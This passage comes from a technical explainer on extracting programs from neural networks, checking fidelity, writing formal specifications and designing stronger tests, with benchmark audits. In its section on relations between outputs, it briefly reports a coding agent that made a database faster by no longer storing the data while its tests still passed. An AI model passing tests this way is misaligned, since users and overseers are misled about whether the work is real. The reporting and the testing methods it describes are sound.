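The method could not extract a program for binary addition from the best Transformer, which got 50% of sums right at training lengths, 1.1% at lengths from 51 to 100, and none at longer lengths. Michaud's recurrent network had learned the same task with two hidden numbers. If the goal is to obtain a program, it makes sense to choose an architecture that suits the likely algorithm.

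A network can generalise even when extraction fails. The five language-recognising Transformers that generalised but yielded no program all relied on normalisation in a way that no linear operation could reproduce. Developers can avoid some of these problems by planning for extraction before training. The Discrete Transformer of Zhang and colleagues uses discrete values from the start, whereas Huang's method works on an ordinary Transformer. So far, Huang's group has applied their method only to small networks trained on a single task, and they think it unlikely that a simple RASP program could describe a whole language model.

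Language models may become useful for this work. In *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming* (2026), the language model Astra had to modify unfamiliar networks, given only their weights and a description of the task. It passed every scored test on networks with constructed weights, but only 69% of those that used trained weights and were graded on unseen real data. Its successful methods were established mathematics, such as the Chinese remainder theorem. The output in these tests was another network, but an exact rewrite matches the original network on every input, which most extraction methods can't guarantee.

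### Programs that imitate attention heads

For a large language model, a more modest aim is to write programs for individual parts. *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* (Hayes, Li and Andreas, 2026) does this for attention heads, the components in each layer that calculate the weights on earlier positions. It covers all 1,664 heads in four models, the largest of which is Llama-3B.

They recorded each head's attention weights on simple children's stories and gave a summary to another language model, mainly Claude Sonnet 4. That model wrote a Python function to predict the weights from the text alone, and could revise it once after feedback on its best and worst predictions. Generating all the programs cost about $150.

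To score a program, the researchers compared its predicted weights with the real ones. They added up the smaller of the two weights for each pair of positions, then divided that total by the sum of the larger weights, so a perfect match would score 100%. Suppose a head gives three words weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and a program predicts 1, 0 and 0. The smaller weights add up to 0.7 and the larger to 1.3, for a score of 54%.

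The best program for a head was usually one written for a different head, as was the case for 95.8% of the heads in GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. The best programs scored an average of 69% for GPT-2 and 79% for Llama-3B, although an appendix gives 61% for GPT-2. Many of the high-scoring programs are very simple, and a large share of GPT-2's heads mostly attend to the first word.

The researchers also put the programs into the models in place of the real attention weights, because a high score doesn't show that a program captures what the head contributes to the model. Replacing a quarter of the heads raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by as little as 16% on average. Replacing 30–40% of heads did not significantly reduce scores on six question-answering benchmarks.

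The 30–40% figure overstates how much of the model the programs explain, because deleting some heads has little effect. On the benchmarks, deleting heads in GPT-2 had almost the same effect as replacing them with programs until about half were gone. In TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, the two were similar up to about a third. Beyond those points the programs did better than deletion, and on perplexity they did better at every level tested in GPT-2 and Llama-3B, so they do capture some of what the heads do.

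These programs are useful for understanding a language model and for suggesting how it might fail. They don't replace the model, because each program predicts only which tokens an attention head attends to, and the network still does the rest of the computation.

### Measuring fidelity

Fidelity is the agreement between a program and its network. To measure it, one runs both on the same inputs and counts how often the outputs match, which doesn't require knowing the right answers. The result can be misleading because it depends on the choice of inputs and on what counts as a match.

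Weiss and colleagues trained two networks to recognise strings with balanced parentheses, nested up to 11 deep. They extracted automata from the networks, using either random strings or their own search to find counterexamples. For one network, random strings produced an automaton that could follow parentheses only three deep. It still agreed with the network on 94% of the training set, which would pass the 90% threshold that Huang and colleagues use for success. The search by Weiss and colleagues produced an automaton that went eight deep and agreed on 99.98%. Random strings are a poor test because they are rarely balanced, so even a crude automaton correctly rejects nearly all of them.

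The measured agreement also depends on whether a match requires every symbol of an answer or only most of them. If a program matches the network on 99% of individual bits and the mismatches are independent, it will match on 90% of complete ten-bit answers but only 53% of 64-bit ones. Huang's group counts a match only if the predictions agree at every position that matters for the task.

A program that matches its network at one input length may not match it at another. When Huang's group required programs to match only at the training lengths, they could extract programs from some networks that had failed to generalise. Such a program may behave quite differently from its network on longer inputs, so it can't explain why the network fails there. Using a program to predict a network's behaviour on long inputs therefore requires comparing the two on long inputs.

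Looking inside the network can provide better evidence than comparing answers. For the adder, one could start the network from a hidden state in each of the four clusters, feed it each of the four possible pairs of bits, and check that its output and next cluster match the program's. If they match for every possible hidden state in each cluster, and the network starts in the right cluster, then the network and the program give the same outputs for inputs of any length, because each step begins where the previous one ended. Checking only a sample of hidden states supports this conclusion but doesn't prove it.

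For larger networks, researchers often look for a circuit, a small part of the network that is responsible for some behaviour. They test it by disabling or replacing the rest of the network and measuring how well the behaviour is preserved, a measure called faithfulness. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) reports that the worse of two circuits can score higher on this measure. In one set of pairs where this happened, the higher-scoring circuit performed an average of 11.75 percentage points worse on held-out data. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) presents algorithms that find circuits with provable guarantees. One of them removes components only while a stated faithfulness condition still holds, and stops when removing any single remaining component would violate it.

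Fidelity also connects the error rates of the program and the network. If they disagree on a fraction d of a set of inputs, their error rates on that set differ by at most d. For example, if the network is wrong on 0.1% of inputs and the program disagrees with it on 0.5%, the program is wrong on at most 0.6%. If the program is known to be correct and each input has only one right answer, every disagreement is a mistake by the network, so d equals the network's error rate.

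### Choosing what to deploy

A proof that an extracted program is correct applies to the network only if one also proves that the network matches the program on every input. Michaud's Dafny proof, for example, is about the extracted adder and does not establish what the network would do with untested pairs of numbers. In *Learning Programs as Neural Networks for Generalization and Reuse*, Hara and Watanabe (2026) prove separately that an extracted formula equals the network and that it equals the target.

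If the program covers the whole task and right answers are clearly defined, it is usually better to deploy the program instead of the network. How closely the program matches the network then hardly matters, because the network was a way of finding the program, and differences that correct the network's mistakes are improvements.

Without such a definition, fidelity matters a great deal. For instance, nobody can write down exactly which continuation of a sentence is right, so we can judge a program that imitates part of a language model against little except the model and its data. High fidelity then shows that the program copies the model well, including any faults.

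If people will use the network itself, it needs its own tests or its own proof. The program can help with the testing. For example, if its code ignores carries from more than ten positions away, a tester knows to try a longer carry on the network. If the program is known to be correct, it can also supply the expected answers for as many test inputs as the tester wants. A language model with some of its attention heads replaced by programs differs from both the original model and the programs, so it needs testing as a whole.

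The same applies to a program that someone edits after extraction. Replacing the 10 in the adder's loop with the length of the input is a sensible repair, but the network's test scores and its agreement with the original program at ten bits are not direct evidence that the edited program works at eleven bits. That evidence has to come from testing the edited code or proving it correct.

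## Stating what counts as correct

The specification provides the right answers that tests compare with the program's output, and the theorem that a proof must establish. A mistake in the specification can therefore let a wrong program pass every test and also have a valid proof. A specification consists mainly of a precondition, which sets the declared domain, and a postcondition, which the output must satisfy.

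### A specification for the adder

The extracted adder works on lists of bits, whereas ordinary addition works on numbers, so the specification needs a function that converts one into the other. In Dafny, it could look like this:

```dafny
predicate IsBits(s: seq<int>) {
  forall i :: 0 <= i < |s| ==> s[i] == 0 || s[i] == 1
}

function Value(s: seq<int>): int {
  if |s| == 0 then 0 else s[0] + 2 * Value(s[1..])
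}

method Add(s: seq<int>, t: seq<int>) returns (answer: seq<int>)
  requires |s| == 10 && |t| == 10 && IsBits(s) && IsBits(t)
  ensures |answer| == 10 && IsBits(answer)
  ensures Value(answer) == (Value(s) + Value(t)) % 1024
```

`Value` reads a list as a binary number with the lowest bit first, and `|s|` is the length of `s`. The `requires` line is the precondition that both inputs are lists of ten bits. The `ensures` lines are the postcondition. A wrong answer on eleven-bit numbers does not violate this specification, because the caller must ensure that the inputs meet the precondition.

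Both `ensures` lines are necessary. *AuXSpec* (2026), which describes a system for turning informal tasks into formal specifications, requires a postcondition to state what kind of object the result must be and what distinguishes the correct result from others of that kind. The first line requires ten bits, and the second specifies which ten bits are correct. Without the first line, the list 10, 0, 0 and so on would be an acceptable answer to 3 + 7, because its value is 10.

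The `% 1024` takes the remainder after division by 1,024, so the specification requires 1,000 + 100 to give 76. That is right for a hardware counter that wraps round and wrong for a bank balance. Someone has to decide, and there are at least three reasonable choices:

| Required output | Pairs in the domain | Answer to 1,000 + 100 | Extracted program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum modulo 1,024, in ten bits | 1,048,576 | 76 | Correct |
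| Exact sum in ten bits, for sums below 1,024 | 524,800 | Not in the domain | Correct |
| Exact sum in eleven bits | 1,048,576 | 1,100 | Wrong |

A fourth choice is to require the exact sum in ten bits for every pair, but no program can do this because ten bits cannot represent a sum of 1,100.

The second row shows how a narrower precondition can make a program correct without any change to its code. This is legitimate if users know about the restriction, but it can also happen by accident. *VERINA* (2025), a benchmark for writing code together with its specification and proof, gives an example where a language model required a number k to be smaller than the number of distinct items in a list. The two could also validly be equal, but a proof based on the model's precondition would not have covered that case.

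### Reference programs, complete descriptions and partial properties

The simplest specification is often a reference program that people already trust. A Python test of the adder can convert both inputs to ordinary integers, add them with Python's own `+`, take the remainder, and compare the result with the adder's output. The reference can be slow, since only the tests use it, but it should work differently from the program it checks. Hughes (2020), in *How to Specify It!*, warns against replicating the code in its own test, because any misunderstanding in the original will probably be repeated in the copy. A second ripple-carry adder by the same programmer would therefore be a poor reference. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) gives a more independent example, in which a loop that adds the whole numbers up to n must return n(n +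 1)/2.

A complete logical description determines the output for every input without giving a procedure for finding it. Addition modulo 1,024 has a very short one. Let next(b) be the number after b, with next(1,023) = 0. Then:

a + 0 = a

a + next(b) = next(a + b)

The first equation gives 5 + 0 = 5. The second then gives 5 + 1 = 6, 5 + 2 = 7 and so on, until every sum is determined. Any program that satisfies both equations for all inputs must be correct.

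Partial properties hold for the correct program but also for some wrong ones. Walker's lecture *From Properties to Tests* illustrates this with an example adapted from the programmer Scott Wlaschin. A tester tries to specify addition through general properties, while a malicious colleague keeps writing wrong programs that satisfy them. The tester first requires that a + b = b + a, then that adding 1 twice give the same result as adding 2 once. A program that always returns zero satisfies both. The tester rules it out by requiring that adding 0 change nothing, which connects the output to the input.

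Walker notes that even these three properties do not quite guarantee a correct program. The last program below shows why. All four use wrap-around arithmetic on ten-bit numbers:

| Wrong program | a + b = b + a | Adding 1 twice equals adding 2 | Adding 0 changes nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always returns zero | Satisfied | Satisfied | Broken |
| Adds without ever carrying | Satisfied | Broken | Satisfied |
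| Subtracts | Broken | Satisfied | Satisfied |
| Adds if either number is 0, 1 or 2, otherwise returns zero | Satisfied | Satisfied | Satisfied |

The last program gives the wrong answer for more than 99% of pairs, yet a computer could prove that it has all three properties for every input. The complete description rules the program out, because 5 + 2 = 7 means that 5 + 3 must be 8, but the program returns zero for 5 + 3.

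Replacing the middle property with the general law (a + b) + c = a + (b + c) would not be enough either. An extracted adder that failed to carry would still pass, because addition without carrying is "exclusive or" on each pair of bits, which satisfies that law and the other two properties.

Hughes planted eight bugs in a search tree and compared how well several kinds of specification detected them. Properties that checked only whether each operation returned a well-formed tree missed five of the bugs. A program that always returned an empty tree would satisfy all of these properties. Comparison with a simple reference model, an ordered list, found all eight bugs and needed fewer tests. On average, a property that could detect a bug did so after 5.8 random tests if it used the model, compared with 56 for properties that compared two related calls and 77 for postconditions on a single call.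 Hughes explains that the model specifies each operation completely, while the other properties often check only special cases. That explanation should apply more widely, although this was one small example with bugs he chose himself.

Partial properties are still useful. A single violation proves that a program is wrong, and sometimes nobody can write a stronger specification. But proving that a program satisfies a few such properties does not show that it is correct.

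### Mayer's objection about addition

Mayer's objection to Tegmark's demonstration concerns this step. Mayer objected that proving an adder correct seems to require already having one, and expected the problem to resemble one from software testing, where people who try to write down general properties of their code often find they have accidentally written the code again.

For addition, the objection is partly right, because the Dafny specification above uses `+`, Dafny's built-in integer addition. The proof still isn't circular, because the extracted program works bit by bit with a carry, and its carry rule could have been wrong. The two equations for counting also show that one can define addition without having an adder.

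Mayer's own reply is that a specification should on average be much shorter than the program, because it is easier to say what is right than how to get it. In sorting, for example, the output must be in ascending order and contain the same items as the input, each the same number of times. Those two conditions are a complete specification for lists of integers, and they don't mention comparing, swapping or merging. They apply to both quicksort and merge sort, which work in quite different ways, and would apply equally to a new sorting method that a network had discovered.

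The gap can be much larger. In Walker's example, splitting a number into prime factors is far harder than multiplying the factors together and checking that each is prime. Extraction followed by proof is most useful for tasks like this, where people can say precisely what counts as a right answer but have no good program for finding one. Addition was a convenient first demonstration because it is simple, but its simplicity also makes it a poor guide to how useful the method might be.

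### Specifications that require too little

Even the specification for sorting is easy to get wrong. *IronSpec* (Goldweber, Yu and colleagues) describes a common beginner's version that requires only ascending order. A program that returns an empty list for every input satisfies it, and so does one that turns 1, 6, 7, 2 into 1, 42, 100. The opposite mistake is to also require the output to be identical to the input, including its order, which is impossible unless the list is already sorted. When a specification is too strong, the proof usually fails and reveals the mistake, but one that is too weak makes the proof easier, so nothing seems wrong.

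Experts make the same mistake in larger systems. Goldweber's group found ten errors in the specifications of six verified systems. One of the systems was an encryption library from Amazon Web Services. Its specification would have allowed an encryption function that returned a single zero byte for every message. The code appeared to be correct, but a later change could have broken it without causing the proof to fail.

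A specification can also be vacuous, meaning that no input satisfies its precondition. Any conclusion is then provable. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, describe a case from the FaithformBench benchmark. A language model had to translate the false statement "3<sup>x</sup> = 5, so 3<sup>x+2</sup> = 51" into formal logic. The correct value of 3<sup>x+2</sup> is 45. The model declared x to be a natural number, and since no natural number satisfies 3<sup>x</sup> = 5, the false statement became a theorem.

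Problems like these matter more now that language models write programs, specifications and proofs together. Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) measured how much such proofs establish in *Verified but Vacuous*. They rebuilt an existing system in which a language model writes a program in Dafny, Dafny verifies it, and a compiler turns it into Python. They used Claude Opus 4.7 to generate ten programs for each problem in three sets of simple coding tasks. For each accepted program, they checked whether it had any postcondition, and whether a postcondition referred to a definition in a separate specification file.

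| Task set | Programs | Accepted by Dafny | Of those accepted: any postcondition | Of those accepted: refers to separate specification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 1,640 | 99.1% | 5.3% | 1.9% |
| LeetCodeDataset | 2,280 | 97.2% | 9.6% | 2.7% |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 10,550 | 92.2% | 10.6% | 2.3% |

About nine in ten of the accepted programs had no postcondition. Dafny had proved some basic facts about these programs, such as that they always finish, but not that their final answers were right. The last column is less informative because, as Vempaty and colleagues point out, a good postcondition fails that check if it is written directly into the program, and an empty one passes if it has a name in the specification file.

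The model probably omitted postconditions because the example in its instructions had none, so these results are not evidence that it was trying to cheat. The example instead listed expected results in statements that Dafny assumes are true during verification and checks only when the program runs. Most of the programs for HumanEval did pass tests, with 92.6% passing the standard set and 77.4% passing a larger one. The 99.1% acceptance rate added little to this evidence that the programs worked.

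The same researchers have their own system, which rejects any program whose postcondition doesn't refer to the separate specification. It produced 1,080 fully verified programs on one set of Rust tasks, of which 11.5% failed hidden tests, and 1,545 on another, of which 14.8% failed. Weak or mistaken specifications are one likely cause, but errors in the translation to Rust or in the tests could also be responsible. On the second set, only 535 of the 1,316 verified programs that passed the tests also passed checks on whether their preconditions and postconditions matched the task, so correct programs with valid proofs often had faulty specifications.

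### Checking a specification

A proof cannot show that a specification matches what people want, because what they want is not a formal object. But one can test a specification much as one tests a program.

The easiest way to check a specification is with worked examples. A specification for addition should allow the answer 10 for 3 + 7 and reject 11. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026) reports that known cases of this kind are effective at revealing incomplete postconditions. Goldweber and colleagues write them as small proofs. They first use the verifier to try to prove that the beginner's sorting specification rejects the output 42, 500 for the input 42, 1, 500. When that fails, they use it to prove that the specification allows this output, which confirms that a program can lose items and still meet the specification.

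Some errors are visible without running anything. If the postcondition never mentions the input, or leaves part of the output unrestricted, something is probably missing. A simple automatic check for this led Goldweber's group to five of the ten errors they found. To check whether a specification is vacuous, one can look for an input that meets the precondition, or use the verifier to try to prove a false statement from it. If the proof succeeds, the precondition contradicts itself.

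A more thorough method is to plant faults in a correct program and check whether the verifier rejects each faulty version. For example, changing the adder's carry rule from `> 1` to `> 0` makes it compute 1 + 0 as 1,023. The faulty program would still satisfy a specification that required only a + b = b + a, because it treats both inputs alike. Tomb and Joshi use a related method in *Static coverage in deductive software verification*, looking for parts of a program that one could replace arbitrarily without making the proof fail. If the specification covered only the lowest bit of the sum, the carry rule would be such a part.

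In *DafnyCert*, Silva, Amaral and colleagues (2026) automated fault planting. Their tool makes small changes to a program, or replaces all of it with something trivial, and keeps the versions that still verify. Because some changes have no effect, it then looks for an input on which one of these versions gives a different output from the original. One program was meant to calculate how many rungs to add to a ladder, but its postcondition required only that the number not be negative. A version containing only `result := 0` therefore also verified, although the original returned 462 for a single rung at height 463 and a maximum step of 1.

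The tool can also prove that a specification allows only one output for each input. It calls the program twice on the same input and uses Dafny to try to prove, from the specification alone, that the results are equal.

Silva's group applied these methods to 3,910 verified programs from two benchmarks whose specifications were already labelled "strong" or "weak". In VeriEquivBench files containing a single program, 70.2% of the specifications labelled strong allowed more than one output. The other benchmark, which people labelled, had 19 such errors among 218 programs (8.7%), so careful reading is evidently not enough to rule out these errors, even in a short specification.

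It is not always desirable for a specification to allow only one output, since a route planner, for example, may have several equally short routes to choose from. Allowing only one output is also never enough to make a specification correct. The specification "the answer is always zero" allows exactly one output for every pair of numbers, so it would pass Silva's strictest check, but it doesn't describe addition. A person still has to compare the specification with the program's purpose, and a good way to do that is to check it against worked examples that the specification's author did not choose.

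### Tasks with no known specification

Nobody knows how to write a specification like the adder's for recognising a pedestrian in a camera image. The precondition is easy to write, since a colour image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels is a list of 3,145,728 numbers, each from 0 to 255. The postcondition would have to specify for which of these lists "pedestrian" is the right answer. A commenter on Tegmark's proposal made the same point about recognising a dog. Mayer thinks it is feasible to write specifications for theorem provers and chess programs, which operate in surroundings that logic can describe completely, but he asks how a specification could even refer to a human being.

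Labels are the usual substitute for a definition of correctness. For example, people record which images in a collection contain a pedestrian. These labels provide right answers only for those images, so they can support an estimate of accuracy but not a proof about all images. They also depend on people's decisions, such as whether a person on a poster or a cyclist pushing a bicycle counts as a pedestrian. Extracting a program from the network doesn't avoid the problem, because the program can match the network exactly and still be wrong.

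Another approach is to specify how the whole car should behave, for example that it never hits anyone. This requires a mathematical model of the road and the people on it. The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* objects that someone must then show the model matches reality.

Partial properties are easier to state. One such property is that the answer stays the same when every pixel becomes slightly brighter. This is a precise numerical condition, and researchers can prove such conditions for some networks. But a program that answers "no pedestrian" to every image also satisfies it, so a proof of this property is useful only alongside good accuracy on labelled images.

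## Designing tests that reach beyond the training data

A specification determines which answers are right, but a tester still has to choose the inputs. Random inputs that resemble the training data are a weak test, because training has already pushed the network to get those right. A better method is to check that the test inputs are new, then make them longer and larger, add boundary cases, check relations between outputs, and finally have a computer search for failures. This order starts with the checks that take the least work, and each step can find faults that the earlier ones miss.

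### Keep training inputs out of the test

A test on training inputs can't distinguish a general rule from memorised answers, so the tester first removes any test inputs that also appear in the training data.

Ten-bit numbers provide almost no unseen pairs for testing the adder network. Michaud and colleagues trained it on at least about 41 million examples, and only 1,048,576 pairs exist. If they drew fresh random examples throughout, each pair appeared at least 39 times on average, and very probably none was missed. A perfect score on ten-bit pairs would then be no evidence that the network works on new inputs. The network probably didn't memorise the answers, but we infer that from its size of only a few dozen weights, not from the test.

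Repeats are harder to detect when a language model writes or rewrites the program, because its training data may include published tests and their solutions. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, OpenAI (2026) examined a benchmark of 500 repair tasks from open-source Python projects. Every leading model it checked could reproduce the human-written fix or exact details of the problem for some tasks. Given only a task's identifier, Gemini 3 Flash produced the correct new line of code and the line numbers where it belonged.

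This step finds faults in the test, not in the program. Cases that are rare in the training distribution will also be rare among new inputs drawn from it.

### Longer inputs and larger numbers

The published adder can't pass any eleven-bit test, because its loop always runs ten times and it returns ten bits. On lists shorter than ten it crashes. Before trying other lengths, a tester must replace `range(10)` with `range(len(s))`, add zeros at the high end of the shorter number so that both lists have the same length, and decide what should happen to the last carry. If the sum wraps round at the new length, a test can look like this:

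```python
def bits(number, length):
    return [(number >> i) & 1 for i in range(length)]

def check(a, b, length):
    expected = bits((a + b) % 2**length, length)
    assert add(bits(a, length), bits(b, length)) == expected
```

The function `bits` turns a number into a list with the lowest bit first, and `check` compares the program's answer with the result of Python's addition. The network reads one position at a time, so a tester can give it more positions without modifying it.

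Testing one bit beyond the training length may not be enough. The ten-position rule calculates each carry from only the ten positions below it. No carry in an eleven-bit answer with wrap-around depends on more than ten positions, so the rule is right on all 4,194,304 eleven-bit pairs. It first fails at twelve bits, and then on only one pair in 4,096. Keeping the last carry as an extra output bit would expose the error at eleven bits. It therefore makes sense to test several lengths, such as 11, 12, 20, 64 and 1,000, and some shorter than the training examples.

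Tests also need numbers outside the range of the training data. The program that Michaud's group extracted for adding the last two numbers in a list sets a variable to 99 at the start and adds 99 again on every pass. The 99 could be a limit left over from the training data, but the program gives the right answers for 1,000 and −5, and a line of algebra shows that the 99s cancel for any input. Some designs make this test unnecessary. The sorting networks of Li and colleagues receive only the results of comparisons between items, so multiplying every item by a million doesn't change their input.

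Longer inputs expose loops that run a fixed number of times and rules that look only a short distance back, but random inputs can still miss a rare pattern. For example, a carry rule that looks back only thirty positions would fail on only about one in 130 million random pairs of 64-bit numbers.

### Boundary cases

Boundary cases are inputs at the edges of the domain, or inputs that push one part of the algorithm to its limit. For the adder, they include zero plus zero, the largest number plus itself, and all ones plus one. At 64 bits, adding one to all ones starts a carry in the lowest position that runs through all the remaining positions, so this single test exposes the thirty-position rule.

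A tester can check carries more systematically by choosing where each one starts and how far it travels. Both numbers get a 1 where the carry should start, one gets a 1 and the other a 0 in each position it should pass through, and both get 0s everywhere else. With 64-bit numbers there are 2,080 combinations of starting position and length, and a computer can test them all in well under a second.

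Boundary cases for a sorting program would include an empty list, a list already in order and a list with repeated items. Repeated items matter particularly for the networks of Li's group, because they learned from shuffled versions of the list 0, 1, 2 and so on, in which no number occurs twice.

Boundary tests find faults that someone has thought of, but other faults can be strange. For example, one neural multiplier got 2 × 2 right but failed when 99 zeros preceded each 2.

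### Relations between outputs

Property-based testing generates many random inputs and checks that a stated property holds for each one. If the property relates the outputs of two or more runs, the method is also called metamorphic testing. For example, an addition program should return the same sum when its two inputs are swapped. The tester doesn't need to know the sum, so this method is useful when correct answers are hard or impossible to get. Someone testing a route planner on two-way streets may not know the shortest distance from A to B, but can check that the planner gives the same distance from B to A.

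Each relation is sensitive to particular faults. The table shows how some tests would fare against four faulty adders, assuming a few thousand random inputs for each test except the single sum in the third column:

| Fault | Random 10-bit pairs | Random 64-bit pairs | 64 ones plus one | Swapped arguments, 64-bit | a + 0, 64-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loop stops after ten positions | Missed | Found | Found | Missed | Found |
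| Carry looks back only ten positions | Missed | Found | Found | Missed | Missed |
| Carry looks back only thirty positions | Missed | Almost certainly missed | Found | Missed | Missed |
| Carry continues past a 1 in `s` but not past a 1 in `t` | Found | Found | Missed | Found | Missed |

Adding zero never produces a carry, so it can't reveal a fault in the carry rule, but it does reveal lost bits. Swapping the arguments reveals a fault only if the adder treats the two numbers differently. The last adder in the table correctly adds one to a row of 64 ones, but it fails when the arguments are swapped. For 64 ones plus one, the first adder returns ten zeros instead of 64. Both outputs equal zero, so a test that compared only their values would miss the error.

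Testing the extracted adder with its arguments swapped is unnecessary, because its code combines `s[i]` and `t[i]` only in ways that don't depend on their order. The test is worth running on the network, which has separate weights for its two inputs.

Testing too few relations can miss serious faults. *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards* (Lorica, 2026) describes a coding agent that made a database six times faster by no longer storing the data. The database still passed its tests, but checking that data put into it could be read back would probably have caught the fault. The same kind of relation suits compression software, where compressing a file and then decompressing it must give back the original.

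### Searching for failures

A fuzzer is a program that generates test inputs, usually by making small changes to earlier ones. Liu, Xia and colleagues built one for Python programs in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023). ChatGPT first generated difficult inputs for each task. The fuzzer then altered them repeatedly, for instance by adding 1 to a number or by removing or repeating an item in a list. It discarded inputs that broke the task's precondition and compared the tested program's output on the rest with a reference solution's.

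Many fuzzers favour inputs that make the program run lines of code it has not run before. That doesn't help with the adder, because every ten-bit pair runs every line. A fuzzer would do better to measure the longest carry in each input, keep the inputs with long carries, and try to extend them.

A solver treats the input bits as unknowns, turns the program and the specification into logical conditions, and looks for values that make the two disagree. For 64-bit addition, there are 128 unknown bits. The solver can work backwards from a wrong output bit, so it could find a pair of numbers that breaks the thirty-position rule without trying millions of sums. If it establishes that no pair makes a program disagree with the specification, it has proved the program correct, but only for 64-bit inputs.

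Fuzzing can run for days without hitting a rare failure, and solvers often run out of time on harder operations such as multiplication. Neither will report a failure that the specification permits.

Planted faults can reveal a weak set of tests as well as a weak specification. Liu's group used planted faults, code coverage, and wrong answers from other language models to choose a smaller set of tests for each task. This reduced the average from 764 tests per task to about 16, with little loss in the ability to catch wrong programs.

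### When better tests changed the verdict

Liu and colleagues expanded HumanEval, a set of 164 Python problems that developers used to compare language models. The original averaged fewer than ten tests per problem, and their version, HumanEval+, had about 80 times as many. Across 26 models, the extra tests lowered measured success rates by up to 19.3–28.9%, depending on how many attempts each model had. They also changed the ranking. Two open models that had appeared no better than ChatGPT scored higher than it on HumanEval+. Some of HumanEval's reference solutions were wrong.

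One of ChatGPT's failures shows how a wrong program can pass weak tests. The task was to return the items that two lists share, in ascending order. ChatGPT's program sorted the shared items but then put them in a Python set, which doesn't preserve order. Small numbers often come out of a set in ascending order, so the program passed the original tests. When both lists are 6, 8, 1, it returns 8, 1, 6 instead of 1, 6, 8.

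These results are from 2023, and today's models are far better at such problems. Researchers still use HumanEval+, for example in *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026).

Tests can also be wrong in the other direction. In February 2026, OpenAI reported on 138 tasks from SWE-bench Verified that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in the tests or the task description in 59.4% of cases:

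- **Tests that were too narrow (35.5%).** These required details that the task never mentioned. In one case, the tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct solution that gave the function another name failed.
- **Tests that were too wide (18.8%).** These checked for extra features. One task described a single bug in a mathematical function, but its tests also covered two others.
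- **Other faults (5.1%).**

The 59.4% applies only to tasks that were difficult for o3, which are more likely than the rest to have faulty tests. That is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the whole benchmark, though tasks outside the audit may have faults too.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, then audited that too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken, and withdraws the recommendation. Some tests were again too strict. Others let incomplete solutions pass, which human reviewers chose as the main problem in 9.4% of the 731 public tasks. An automated review put the figure at 4.1%.

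When a distilled algorithm fails a test, the test itself may therefore be wrong and needs checking first. The ten-bit adder would fail on about half of all pairs if it were tested against exact sums, even though its answers for those pairs are correct under the wrap-around specification. The quickest check is to work through one failure by hand.

### Do programs generalise better than networks?

Some researchers have argued that a learned rule generalises better if it takes the form of code. Much of the evidence concerns policies, which are rules that choose an agent's next action from what it observes. In *Synthesizing Programmatic Policies that Inductively Generalize*, Inala, Bastani and colleagues (2020) trained policies that are small state machines. Their main example is a simulated car leaving a tight parking space. The policy steers forwards and left until the car is close to the one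 in front, then backwards and right until it is close to the one behind, and repeats this until the car can get out. A tighter space needs more repetitions, so a policy that has learned the loop in wide spaces should also work in narrow ones.

Inala's group compared state machines with neural networks on six control tasks, using harder conditions for testing than for training. On four tasks, the state machines reached the goal safely in all 1,000 test runs. On the other two, which involved flying through an obstacle course, they sometimes crashed near the end. The networks did well in training but badly in testing, with two exceptions. *Imitation-Projected Programmatic Reinforcement Learning* (2019), by Verma and colleagues, reports a similar gap in simulated car racing, where on unfamiliar tracks a neural driver crashed significantly more often than a program.

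Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025), in *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*, revisited these experiments and argued that differences in training explained much of the gap. In the racing task, the program drove more slowly than the network, taking 61 seconds to lap one training track against the network's 54, so they halved the reward for speed and trained 30 new networks. Of the 13 that learned to complete that track, 76% could also complete one unfamiliar track and 69% another. With the original reward, every network had crashed on both. But the other 17 new networks never learned to complete the training track, whereas the programs from all three training runs completed the unfamiliar tracks.

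The second experiment used Karel, a simple world in which an agent moves around a grid. Both programs and networks trained on grids of 8 × 8 or 12 × 12 cells, and the test grids were 100 × 100. One earlier network could see the whole grid. Another sensed only the cells around the agent, as the programs did, but it had an internal memory that made it harder to train, and it often failed even on the small grids. Rajabpour and colleagues gave a simpler network the same limited view, plus a record of its last action. The table shows average scores on the large grids, where 1 is perfect:

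| Task | Program | Network with full view | Simpler network with limited view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climb stairs | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Escape a maze | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Top off markers | 0.21 | 0.01 | 1.00 |
| Visit four corners | 0.45 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Harvest | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 |

The limited view matters because an agent that sees only nearby walls can learn to follow the wall on its right, which works in a maze of any size. The sorting networks from Li's group improved in the same way when they processed only a few positions at a time.

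In the parking task, two of 30 state machines handled all 100 test positions and none of 15 networks did, but the networks succeeded slightly more often on average in the test, at 18% against 16%. These state machines did far worse than those of Inala's group, who had trained five and reported the one that did best in training. Reporting the best of five explains only part of the difference, because if two in 30 succeed completely, a batch of five will include a complete success only about 29% of the time.

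These experiments suggest that code helps mainly because a short program uses few inputs and has little room for special cases. A designer can give a network some of the same advantages, and a program without a general rule will still fail on larger inputs. A distilled algorithm therefore needs the same tests on unfamiliar inputs as the network it came from. It does have other advantages. For example, Inala and colleagues improved their parking policy by editing its steering angle and distance thresholds by hand, which has no simple equivalent in a network.

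Rajabpour and colleagues expect programs to have a clearer advantage over neural policies on tasks that need a data structure such as a queue, a list whose oldest item is removed first. They tested this with a maze that has few walls to follow. A language model wrote programs, and a search procedure kept the better ones and returned them to the model for improvement. After 21 rounds, this process had produced breadth-first search, a textbook method that uses a queue to find a shortest path in a maze of any size. The neural policies scored 0.09 on average even on the small training maze. The comparison is uneven because breadth-first search assumes that the agent can jump between distant cells, and because the algorithm was very probably in the language model's training data.

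## Working out how much a clean test record shows

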